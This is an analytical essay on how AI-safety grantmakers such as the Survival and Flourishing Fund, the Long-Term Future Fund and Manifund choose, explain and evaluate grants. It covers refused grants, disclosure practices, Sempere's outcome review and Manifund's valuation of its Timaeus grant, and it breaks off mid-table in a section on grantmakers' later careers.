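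The recommenders' complaint about wasted work is strong even if every refusal was justified. SFC could have excluded a type of project before anyone evaluated it, or told recommenders that it might refuse some of their choices. But excluding a whole type would have meant turning away harmless advocacy along with the projects SFC feared. Neither recommender had seen the September explanation when they wrote their criticisms, so they were not responding to it.

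In these statements, SFC did not name the refused projects or give their total value. Habryka's estimate covered only advocacy groups that lost access to Speculation Grants. It does not show how many of those groups the recommenders later chose or how many SFC ultimately refused.

### The advisory panel

During 2026, SFC asked nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals, roughly one in six of those in the round. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments. SFC then decided for itself which grants to facilitate.

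Early messages to Speculators and recommenders described the panel as a body that could approve or veto grants by vote. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now calls this a miscommunication caused by confusion within SFC about the panel's role, and Ashkie took responsibility for it. The panel has no formal part in the S-Process, and its opinions don't bind anyone. Manifund describes the panel as a response to the round's problems, but SFC says it was already advising on the round's grants and that the mistaken description was one of the problems.

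Four of the nine members agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC had previously worked with all nine or recommended funding for them. They should know more than SFC's staff about whether a project in their field could backfire. They may also compete with the applicant for money, or be reluctant to disagree with SFC because it helps direct grants to them.

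SFC typically tells Speculators and recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many negative, but shares individual responses only with its staff and the funders. This lets a panel member criticise an applicant without starting a public quarrel. But a recommender who sees five negative opinions can't tell whether they came from experts on the subject or from the applicant's closest competitors. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disruption, because it thinks more AI-related grants would then carry serious risks.

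### The withdrawn recommendation

SFF announced its Main Round recommendations on 30 September. The version published by mid-October lists $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher.

SFF said that after the announcement it had learned of public statements by Wentworth, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount. Manifund's account doesn't identify the statements or include a reply from Wentworth, so readers can't judge from it whether the statements justified the decision.

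In September, SFC had declined to arrange certain grants, which by itself would not stop a funder from giving the money directly. But in Wentworth's case, the people who owned the money decided not to give it. SFF also based its decision on his public statements, and did not claim in its explanation that his research had become less valuable.

In earlier rounds, when a Speculation Grant turned out to be larger than the final recommendation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counted the difference as additional money distributed. A recipient can therefore generally plan around an early payment, such as Wentworth's Speculation Grant, once it has arrived. An applicant who hires someone based on an announced recommendation takes a risk, because the money has not yet been paid.

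### When a grant goes wrong

The organisation that pays usually carries more legal risk than the person who recommended the grant. For example, a US charity that paid our researcher $25,000 directly from a donor-advised fund would owe a 20% tax, or $5,000. A manager who agreed to the payment knowing it was taxable could personally owe another 5%, or $1,250.

In the tax code, "fund managers" are the charity's directors and officers, and the employees responsible for the payment. A part-time volunteer who only scored the application would not automatically be one. Private foundations and their managers face the same initial tax rates for prohibited grants, and a foundation that fails to correct the mistake can owe much more. A donor or adviser who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund and receives more than an incidental benefit from it can owe 125% of the benefit's value.

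UK trustees may have to repay a charity's losses themselves if they breached their duties, although the courts and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can excuse trustees who acted honestly and reasonably. Trustees don't breach their duties just because a project fails, so they can practise hits-based giving if they have good reasons for each grant and take reasonable care in checking it.

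The charity may not have much money of its own to cover a mistake. In June 2025, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) had £11.7 million in net current assets but only £62,563 in free reserves, which exclude restricted funds, designated funds and fixed assets. It also listed damage to its reputation among its main risks, partly because of press coverage of a Charity Commission inquiry.

Recipients also carry some of the risk. If our researcher spent the $25,000 on something unrelated to the project, the host could demand it back under the grant agreement. After FTX collapsed, many small grantees received letters asking for money back even though they had done nothing wrong. SFC says it takes responsibility for the effects of grants. This explains why it refuses some of them, but it isn't a promise to compensate an applicant or anyone a grant harms.

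## What grantmakers publish about their reasons

Some funders would tell the public more than others about our researcher's $25,000 grant. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund would have published a manager's reasons for the grant, sometimes with a list of worries about it. By 2023 the fund might have published only a line in a database, or nothing if the researcher had asked for privacy.

| Source of the grant | Recipient and amount | Who backed it | Reasons |
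|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 reports | Public | The manager who wrote the explanation | An explanation of each grant, from two sentences to many paragraphs |
| Long-Term Future Fund, database | Public unless the grantee objects | Not public | A project summary only |
| Manifund, 2025 cycle | Public | The regrantor | Comments on at least 25 of 146 grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | Public for most recommendations | The track, but not the person | None |

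### What a full explanation contained

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $25,000 to AI Safety Camp, where aspiring researchers worked in groups online for several weeks and then met near Madrid for nine days. Habryka quoted the organisers' plan and explained why he wanted to fund it.

His evidence came mostly from people who had attended earlier camps, whose accounts were broadly positive. He also thought Europe had too few openings for people who wanted to work on alignment. But he wasn't sure that earlier camps had produced significant results, and their reviews suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants. He thought the camp could cause long-term problems in Europe if it became the centre of alignment work there and was not good enough.

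Habryka had also consulted Nicole Ross, who worked on a separate grants program at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had considered funding the camp herself. He included her concerns, such as the risk that very talented people would come away with a low opinion of the field. He concluded that the grant was a good bet because the cost was small compared with the likely benefit. He would want to engage with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

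Readers could later check what Habryka did about this. The fund gave the camp $41,000 in August and $29,000 in November for an event in Toronto. In November he wrote that he had contacted more past participants and that their responses were quite positive overall. He did not mention further talks with the organisers, though he may have had them before the August grant.

Some grantmakers explained what could get applicants more money. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000, partly because nobody worked on it full-time. Habryka wrote that he could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if the project found a competent person to lead it.

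Other managers wrote much less. Matt Wage wrote that the managers gave $40,000 to Shahar Avin, who ran role-playing exercises about AI strategy, because they liked his past work and several people they trusted had recommended him. Habryka had help with his longer write-ups. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) acknowledges that he and his colleague Ben Pace divided the first drafts between them in both rounds, and that Aaron Gertler helped edit them.

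Habryka said he could have given more defensible arguments for some grants but had tried to give his actual reasons. He worried that readers would misunderstand this frankness. In August he warned them that adding up his criticisms would give the wrong impression, because he thought highly of the round as a whole. He also estimated that it was about 25% less cost-effective than the April round.

The reports also disclosed personal ties. Alex Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn and disclosed that Lynn was living with him at the time and helping him with odd jobs. Zhu included Habryka's separate assessment of Lynn. He also disclosed friendships behind two of his other three recommendations in that round.

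The Long-Term Future Fund later updated its April 2019 report to show what happened to the two recommendations that the Centre for Effective Altruism did not approve. The Centre turned down $20,000 for Lauren Lee because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. It then declined a revised version because it fell outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid instead. Another private donor paid for Mikhail Yagudin's books before the Centre had decided. The fund's final total was therefore $875,150 for 21 grants, down from the $923,150 it first announced.

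### The reaction to the April 2019 grants

The detail gave critics much to respond to. One commenter argued that EA Funds should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet people they didn't already know. Habryka replied that the managers had vetted strangers, but that doing this well took at least another five hours per applicant, and often ten. The commenter thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly $1 million, and wrote that if EA Funds couldn't find such people, perhaps it shouldn't be distributing so much.

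Another commenter suggested spending about 5% of the fund on permanent staff, who could collect missing information and give applicants brief feedback. Habryka had already considered something similar.

These exchanges were civil, but public criticism can still affect which grants a manager is willing to make. The 2020 complaint that the fund had become too cautious doesn't show that these comments caused the caution. Nobody has published a fair test, which would compare grants that managers had to explain with grants they made in private.

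### From reports to a database

The Long-Term Future Fund first shortened its explanations in November 2019, when it published a list of 15 grants worth $471,000. It said internal restructuring and other commitments had left too little time for the usual detail, and Habryka planned to add longer explanations within weeks. The fund still gave brief reasons for each grant. For example, it said it gave Joe Collman $10,000 mostly because of referrals and testimonials. He was to study a safety method in which AI systems debate each other.

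The Long-Term Future Fund published longer explanations again the next spring. In EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund April 2020 grants and recommendations* (2020), the case for supporting the careers charity 80,000 Hours included survey data on how many people first heard of effective altruism through it. In May 2021 the fund still described many of its explanations as very detailed. It showed them to grantees before publication and offered applicants who wanted privacy a referral to private donors.

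By early December 2021, EA Funds had made public reports optional. It said that declining one would very rarely affect the chances of individuals and new organisations, but might make established organisations slightly less likely to get a grant.

The reports were also taking longer to appear. Judging by their dates on the Effective Altruism Forum, those on the July and December 2021 grants came out about six and eight months after the grants. EA Funds then launched a public database that lists the fund, grantee, amount and a project summary for each public grant. It called the old reports excellent but wanted managers to spend their limited time on evaluation. It hoped to add new grants to the database soon after paying them, but the database was still incomplete when the fund closed.

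Bergal had stopped requiring reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped some managers would write them anyway, but admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that this was obviously not going to happen without her encouragement. The fund published two more long reports, in August 2023 and June 2024. The first covered 16 months of grants, and donors waited about 19 months for explanations of the oldest ones.

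### Grants the public never sees

From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. They received $1.41 million, or 11% of the $13.0 million the fund recommended. Their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all the grants the fund paid, so these were not mainly large payments to organisations.

Grantees could also choose an anonymous entry, which tells donors what they paid for without naming the recipient. In the following eleven months, 25 grantees did so and received $790,251, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. Another 13, who received $529,819, wanted no public report. The two groups made up almost a quarter of the approved applications.

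Several people had told EA Funds that they weren't applying because of the public reports. Some applicants might worry about future employers or need money for mental health care. A 2019 report, for example, quotes a named doctoral student on the compromises he was making on housing, food and health care. The number of people who later chose privacy supports the fund's reasoning, but doesn't show how many of them would not have applied without that option.

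Some donors reacted angrily and asked how they could know the money wasn't going to the managers' friends. After FTX collapsed, several thought the policy had become harder to defend. One wrote that "Don't you trust me?" is a conman's question. This hurt one manager, who found he couldn't disprove the accusation without sophisticated audits and information he didn't have. Disclosing less than before can therefore expose managers to harsher comments than a detailed report does.

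The interim head of EA Funds tried to reassure donors by saying that it referred private grants to private funders. But the fund's figures, from Bergal and colleagues, show 52 unreported grants and only two referrals to other funders. The interim head also said that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. A commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending the funds to "most people", who had no way of assessing those managers.

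One critic proposed letting donors restrict their money to publicly reported grants. The head of EA Funds replied that this would probably change nothing, since other donors' money would pay for the private grants. For the period to April 2023, he was right unless donors had restricted more than about $11.6 million of the $13.0 million, or roughly 89%. Donors could still use the restriction to object on principle.

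### Comments by regrantors

A Manifund regrantor can explain a grant in a public comment on the project's page, where the applicant and other funders can reply. These comments appear around the time of the grant, so other people can use them to decide whether to give.

Manifund's dashboard quotes regrantors' comments only for the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle. Regrantors made 32 grants to those projects, and the quoted comments cover 25 of them. For each of the 25, the regrantor makes at least one specific point about the project's work, its people or its need for money. Those 25 grants make up 17% of the cycle's 146 grants but about 53% of the money.

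The dashboard lists the other 121 grants without reasons. Some regrantors explained theirs elsewhere, as Perez did for his $10,000 grant to Transluce, so the count of 25 explained grants is a minimum. Among the eight largest projects, all the grants without a quoted comment were for $10,000 or less, except Lauren Mangla's $30,000 for research on how AI systems might cooperate with agents they can't communicate with.

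The comments resemble the 2019 reports in some ways. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to the same research after asking several people he trusted about the team. Mangla and Larsen both addressed possible conflicts of interest when they gave to Lightcone Infrastructure. But the quoted passages contain almost no doubts. Hobbhahn came closest when he admitted that Lightcone was outside the area he had meant to fund. Manifund shows only the beginning of most comments, so any doubts may appear in the rest. A regrantor writing on an applicant's own page may also be reluctant to criticise.

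### Amounts without reasons

In its 2025 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed how much each track recommended for each project and which charity would receive the money. It described the purpose of every grant as general support, sometimes adding the name of a project or research group. It named recommenders but didn't link any of them to particular grants.

The amounts don't show why grantmakers chose them. Speculators had approved $520,000 for the Secure AI Project, but the final recommendation was $383,000. The recommenders may have liked the project less than the Speculators did, or thought it already had enough money, and an applicant with a similar plan would want to know which.

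The fund already has written reasons, because recommenders must write a note on each application they evaluate. Publishing those notes would take less work than writing new reports, but recommenders might become less frank and applicants might want to see the notes first. Tallinn, the only funder of the 2025 round, could read the reasons before deciding what to pay, so the fund didn't need public explanations to persuade him. The Long-Term Future Fund raised money from the public, so it had more to gain from explaining its decisions.

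### Shared knowledge or more grants

Bergal described a choice between "contributing to the epistemic commons", the field's shared knowledge, and "making more (good) grants". She had always found the argument for making more grants more convincing for this fund. She still endorsed ending mandatory reports and allowing private grants, but she regretted that so few reports had come out and thought people could reasonably disagree.

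The fund never published how long its reports took to write. If reporting on each grant took an hour, the 34 grants of 2020 would have required less than a week of full-time work. The 263 grants in the year to March 2023 would have required 263 hours, slightly more than a manager working five hours a week would work in a year. Six such managers could have used that time to evaluate about 150 more applications. Bergal's decision to stop requiring reports is understandable given the delays applicants already faced.

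The benefits are harder to measure. One reader noticed that the November 2019 list had the wrong description for one grant and two different amounts for another, and the fund made corrections. Others asked why it supported so few medium-sized organisations, and Habryka explained that larger funders were neglecting the smallest projects. His answer helped readers understand the fund, but there is no record of a comment changing a later grant.

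Published reasons may help applicants learn what to propose. When EA Funds launched the database, it said that prospective applicants often asked what it supported. A list of past projects partly answers this, but Habryka's remarks on Metaculus were more useful because they described what was missing. The fund's later posts about invented or disguised applications offered some of the same help without exposing anyone. But those posts can't help outsiders judge actual decisions, and later evaluations of the fund's grants have relied on the original explanations.

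Detailed reasons may also attract donors. A reader who mostly gave to near-term causes thanked the Long-Term Future Fund for its April 2023 report and said such write-ups built understanding and goodwill. Several critics of private grants said they were now less likely to donate. These people described their feelings or intentions, and nobody has compared donations before and after a report. Bergal nevertheless expected reports to become more frequent as the fund raised more of its own money.

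A fund could reduce the work by explaining only some of its grants. The Transformative AI Fund plans to do this in its quarterly reports, alongside totals by subject and grant size. EA Funds describes the new fund as "transparent by default". The fund will leave a grant out of the database only if it and the grantee agree that the work shouldn't be public, and will still count that grant in the totals. Donors will have to trust the fund to choose representative examples, whereas explaining a random sample would prevent it from deliberately leaving out embarrassing grants.

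## How the grants have turned out

The Long-Term Future Fund made 823 grants in nine years. The most systematic public check on their results, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), covers 23 of them.

### Sempere's review

Sempere looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He read the managers' published reasons for each grant, then searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for results. He contacted few people, partly to keep the cost down and partly to find out how much an outsider could learn this way. He did not judge another five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest.

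| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Below hopes | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't show how he got the figure. If the first two rows count as successes, the rate depends on which grants go into the total.

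| Grants included | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 in his table | 48% | 41% |
| The 17 with enough information | 65% | 63% |
| All 28, treating the unknown and unjudged ones as failures | 39% | 33% |

Only the last row fits his range. He may have been giving a rough impression, or he may have been counting all 28 grants, although he left the five unjudged ones out of his published percentages.

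The success rate depends most on the six grants whose outcomes Sempere couldn't judge. They averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the grants he could judge, and if all six had gone well, the success rate for the 23 grants would be 74%. He first assumed that recipients with nothing online had achieved nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. For example, a search like his would miss a researcher who spent six months showing that a promising method fails and told only a few colleagues.

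Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated a cost of about 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant better than expected. He admitted that views matter only if they lead to something else, such as new researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure.

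The other example was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Its founder told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, and that it had since supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere, who couldn't read its Russian website, thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier. He judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

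When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A long shot, such as Habryka's grant to Alex Turner, could therefore get the same rating as a safe conference grant even if they achieved very different things.

Sempere kept the other assessments private because a harsh or mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. Outsiders can't check his ratings or see which kinds of grants failed.

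In general, he found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than those who hadn't, and that grants for conferences and workshops usually produced the promised results. Researchers with clear plans also did well, but he warned that he might be calling plans unclear because they had failed. A fund that favoured people with prior experience would also favour those who could afford to work unpaid first.

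### What a success rate can't show

Sempere found the fund's success rate intuitively disappointing, although he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader instead thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another noticed that about as many grants had beaten expectations as had fallen short, and took this as a sign that the managers' expectations were accurate.

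The table fits all three readings because it doesn't show how large the successes were. If ten grants each produce a decent paper, the success rate is 100%. If nine produce nothing and the tenth leads to a new research field, the rate is only 10%, but a hits-based funder would much prefer that outcome. One commenter pointed out that a single grant could account for 99% of the value in Sempere's sample. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the weakest parts of his review.

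The results also predate a big change in how the fund worked. By 2023 it was making far more grants, mostly on one manager's evaluation, and nobody has published a similar review of those later grants.

### Later checks on the fund

In 2022 one critic of EA Funds concluded that it had never published an assessment of grants after making them, and learned of Sempere's review only later. The fund did collect progress reports from recipients every six months, which would have helped with such an assessment. One manager said that if he had more time, better public retrospectives would be among the first things he worked on.

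In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal named seven grantees whose grants she considered "great", including Miles, the prediction market site Manifold Markets, the research training program SERI MATS and the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project. She thought the fund's overall impact was positive and had no particular reason to think the quality of its grants had declined. But her list contains no failures, so readers can't use it to estimate how often the fund chose well.

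Zhang and colleagues cited the progress report of one student, who wrote that he had published several new papers, won places on four of the six PhD programs he applied to, and finished his degree three months early, so he didn't need all of his grant. The fund also highlighted Logan Smith, whom it had paid $40,000 every six months for two years. His team used a technique called sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features inside language models, and Anthropic later published similar work that drew much more attention. Published work like this is better evidence than a list of favourites because other researchers can examine it.

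The managers sometimes discussed failures when critics raised them. In July 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to a small company for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic searching the public grants database found no sign of the game. The manager who had evaluated the application agreed the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find, and he pointed out that most software startups produce nothing either.

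Another member of the team doubted that even a finished game would have helped. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had drawn more than 450,000 players in 11 days, but he knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. The first manager knew several people who had learned safety ideas from the game and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Two people at the same fund disagreed this much about a finished and popular project, so collecting more facts about outcomes won't settle every argument about value.

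Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluated the fund more formally. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the fund because it had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money. The charity wanted faster replies and better records of the reasons for grants. It knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks, but it had evaluated only two funds in that area.

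These findings are mainly about process. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, which left little time to trace what hundreds of recipients had achieved. They also had limited expertise in the field, and their charity and the fund both belonged to Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can acknowledged that the work had substantial limitations but considered it a clear improvement on having no independent evaluations of grantmakers.

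A survey of recipients could show what they would have done without the money and whether they stayed in the field. EA Funds surveyed donors about the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants*, 2020), but donors know much less about these things than recipients do. No similar survey of recipients seems to be public. People who left the field might not answer one, and people hoping for another grant would have a reason to praise the last one they received.

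### Manifund's calculation for Timaeus

Manifund claims in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) that a single $143,000 grant in 2023 was worth more than all the money its regrantors had been given to spend since the program began.

The grant helped start Timaeus, which raised $599,700 in 2023. That included the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) a few months later. Coefficient Giving added $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

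Manifund treated Timaeus like a startup and asked what its early investors would have earned.

- Timaeus supplied about half of Resolution's founding team, and the UK's AI Security Institute supplied most of the rest. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and called this conservative.
- $32 million is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023.
- 53 times the regrantors' $143,000 is $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting up to then.

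An investor's return normally depends on the price of a company's shares, not on how much money the company raises. Manifund therefore treated each year's donations to Timaeus as one funding round and assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself in every round. If a company always sells a tenth of itself, raising 53 times as much money means that its price is 53 times as high.

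But when a company issues new shares, earlier investors also own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% each time, the 2023 investors would have kept about 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table shows how this dilution and the share of credit affect the result.

| Share of the $160M credited to Timaeus | Value of the $143,000, by Manifund's method | Value if each later round sold 20% |
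|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9M | $1.0M |
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.0M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $3.9M |
| 50% | $19.1M | $9.8M |

By Manifund's method, the grant is worth more than the $5.2 million budget if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit for Resolution's funding. With the smaller stake, the threshold is 27%. Either share is possible, since Timaeus supplied half the founding team. But Geoffrey Irving was in the other half, and Manifund acknowledged that Coefficient might have given the money largely because of him.

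### Why later funding is a poor measure

The $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution has yet to do. It shows that Coefficient's staff think highly of the team, which is some evidence in favour of the 2023 grant, but the staff could be wrong. The calculation does not account for what Timaeus discovered or whether its work made any AI system safer.

Startup investors also rely on other people's opinions when they value a company, but they can sell their shares, and a buyer who pays too much loses money. The regrantors who funded Timaeus have no shares to sell, and Coefficient wouldn't get any money back if it found that it had overvalued the group.

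A large funder can improve its own record under this method. Coefficient's $3.5 million in 2025 would count as having grown about ninefold in a year, entirely because Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution. If it had given $320 million for the same work, all the early funders would appear twice as successful.

The calculation also gives the early donors their full share of everything that followed, and doesn't account for what would have happened if the regrantors had refused. SFF gave Timaeus three times as much a few months later. It might have done so anyway, or Timaeus might have needed the regrantors' money to show that it was worth funding. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, told Manifund that the money let the group "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". His comment supports the claim that regrantors are fast, but suggests that Timaeus would probably have started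 without them.

Manifund argues that a few months can matter a lot. It cites the forecast *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If that is right, three extra months of safety research could be very valuable, though the value would depend on what the researchers did with the time.

Rewarding funders for this kind of success could change which projects they choose. A reader of the Manifund post suggested that when a large funder supports a project, some of the money should repay the small funder who funded it first. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects they expected Coefficient to fund later. The reader thought this would be useful if small funders were faster and achieved more per dollar. The repayments would also draw small funders' money towards projects that were likely to get funded anyway,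 and away from ones that Coefficient was overlooking.

### The defence from hits-based giving

Manifund chose Timaeus as an example of a success after learning how well it had done, and used it in an appeal to donors for at least $2 million. To list more successes, a Manifund employee asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all of Manifund's past regrants in hindsight, and included six of the top eight in the appeal.

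Manifund argues that in hits-based giving, a few successes can prove the value of the whole program. If one grant produces more value than the program cost, and no other grant does serious harm, the program was worthwhile even if the rest achieved nothing. A donor judging past results in that case doesn't need to know the failure rate.

A donor deciding whether to give in 2026 needs to know whether the regrantors are likely to fund another success on the scale of Timaeus. By July 2026 they had funded 201 projects. If each had a one-in-200 chance of succeeding on that scale, even when chosen carelessly, the chance of at least one such success would be 63%. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and knew the research, so Timaeus's success probably wasn't all luck, but one success isn't enough to determine how much was due to his judgement.

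The argument also depends on valuing the one success, the Timaeus grant, correctly, because nothing else in the portfolio can make up for a mistake. If that grant was worth $1 million instead of $7.6 million, the case for the program depends on the other 200 projects.

### Manifund's other successes

The grants in this table, together with Timaeus's, total about $740,000, or 15% of what regrantors had given by July 2026. For several of these grants, Manifund reports both published work and later funding.

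| Project | Regrants | Results Manifund reports | Earlier funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M and assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 | None mentioned |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | Widely used interpretability tools, including Bloom's SAE Lens library | None for Neuronpedia |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | A standard test of whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from a model | None mentioned |
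| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff | No outside funding |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Tests for AI scheming, and growth from eight people to around forty | $2M from Open Philanthropy and SFF |

Apollo is the clearest case of a project that already had large funders. Regrantors supplied about a seventh of its early money, and Manifund admits that this success is less exciting than some others. Manifund had already said in its 2025 announcement that an organisation that has raised more than $1 million should be known to Open Philanthropy and others, and Apollo had raised twice that amount.

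Neuronpedia and ChinaTalk are better evidence that regrantors find projects early. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 from Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF supported it later. ChinaTalk's founder used his grant to spend less time on paid consulting. But other funders eventually supported both projects, so without the regrants they might, again, only have started more slowly.

The software and the benchmark are also easier to evaluate than a later grant. An outsider could count the papers that use SAE Lens or WMDP and ask their authors what they would have used instead. That would measure how people used the work, although a widely used tool can still be of little help in making AI safe.

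### Grants from the S-Process

SFF looks even more successful than the regrantors by Manifund's method. Its $455,000 for Timaeus would now be worth $24 million, and it was also an early funder of Apollo. These results are no more reliable as evidence for the S-Process than for regranting.

SFF's announcements list recipients and amounts but not results, and the recommenders who criticised the process in 2026 hadn't compared the results of past grants either.

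SFF could test the S-Process unusually well because it has each recommender's curves and notes from before anyone knew the results. An evaluator could check whether the 2021 grants that depended on one enthusiastic recommender achieved more per dollar than those with broad support. The evaluator could also use these records to check whether the recommenders funders trusted most had chosen better.

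### A fair test of part-time grantmakers

None of these evaluations can show whether part-time grantmakers choose better than full-time ones, because they don't compare the two on similar grants. A funder could test this by collecting several hundred small applications and randomly assigning half to a part-time committee and half to program officers. Both groups would then have similar applicants, and the funder would give them equal budgets.

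The funder would also have to follow the rejected applicants. Otherwise, a group that picked people who would have succeeded without a grant would look better than one whose money made a difference. Experts who didn't know which group had made each decision would judge the results after perhaps two years and again after five. They would estimate how much each project had achieved instead of only marking it a success or failure. The funder would also record how many hours the grantmakers had spent.

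Sorting the same applications would not test the main advantage Manifund claims for regrantors, which is that they find projects nobody else sees. To test that, the funder could give equal budgets to regrantors and program officers, let them look for their own projects, and compare everything they funded. It would also have to ask whether someone else would have paid for each project. Few researchers would agree to be chosen at random to leave their jobs and become full-time grantmakers, so this test would partly compare the kinds of people who accept each role.

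If 10% of one group's grants were major successes and 5% of the other's were, either test would need about 430 grants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $35,000 per grant, those 860 grants would total about $30 million. Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants by July 2026.

Grantmakers could also write down what they expect from each grant, so that nobody has to reconstruct those expectations later, as Sempere did. The Long-Term Future Fund considered this in 2020, but one manager said that writing a useful set of forecasts for his own organisation took him 5 to 10 hours. A colleague suggested a quicker version, predicting whether a trusted outsider would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. An evaluator could also check whether projects that managers had scored higher did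 better.

With little extra work, an evaluator could also use those old scores to get some evidence of what the money achieved for borderline applicants. The fund raised its threshold at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that it would have rejected 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the new one. The evaluator could compare the recipients of those grants with people who got similar scores in 2023 but no money, though the fall in funding after FTX collapsed would complicate the comparison. This would not provide evidence about full-time grantmakers.

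The FTX Future Fund came closest to running an experiment. It assigned people partly at random to be regrantors or grant recommenders, but it collapsed before its planned review. The review would have compared only two part-time roles.

The closest published comparison is between the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview's staff. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview's process needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's. Longview made fewer and larger grants, so its staff could investigate each one for longer. The recipient of one older grant he checked had done at least as well as Longview predicted.

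Townsend found no good reason to prefer one fund to the other, and he didn't conclude that Longview's grants achieved more per dollar. Longview mostly supported larger organisations that other funders might also have paid for, while the Long-Term Future Fund supported more individuals and new projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded. Townsend saw only some of Longview's records, and Giving What We Can, where he worked, had helped start Longview's fund.

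Giving What We Can will probably evaluate EA Funds' full-time successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to review. It did not carry over its 2023 recommendation because the fund has new managers and a slightly different scope. Those changes would also make it hard to tell whether any improvement came from having full-time staff.

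## Whether part-time grantmaking leads to full-time grantmaking jobs

Part-time grantmaking roles could be worth supporting if they produced future program officers, even if part-time grantmakers choose grants no better than program officers do. When EA Funds introduced guest managers in 2021, Vollmer and SamDeere wrote that guests would develop judgement useful at EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and other employers. Manifund similarly argues in its 2026 appeal that regranting finds promising people and improves their skills, and that some of them have gone on to jobs in AI safety.

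In 2023 EA Funds said it had trouble hiring fund managers, partly because people had few chances to get hands-on grantmaking experience. It understood that Open Philanthropy and other funders had similar difficulties.

### What managers and regrantors did next

The table covers eleven regular managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, starting with the 2018 committee named in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, and nineteen Manifund regrantors. It leaves out the fund's guest managers and five regrantors who gave little or nothing in the 2025 cycle. Most of the information on later jobs comes from Manifund's 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors.

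| What they did next | Long-Term Future Fund managers | Manifund regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time grantmaking | 1: Bergal | 0 |
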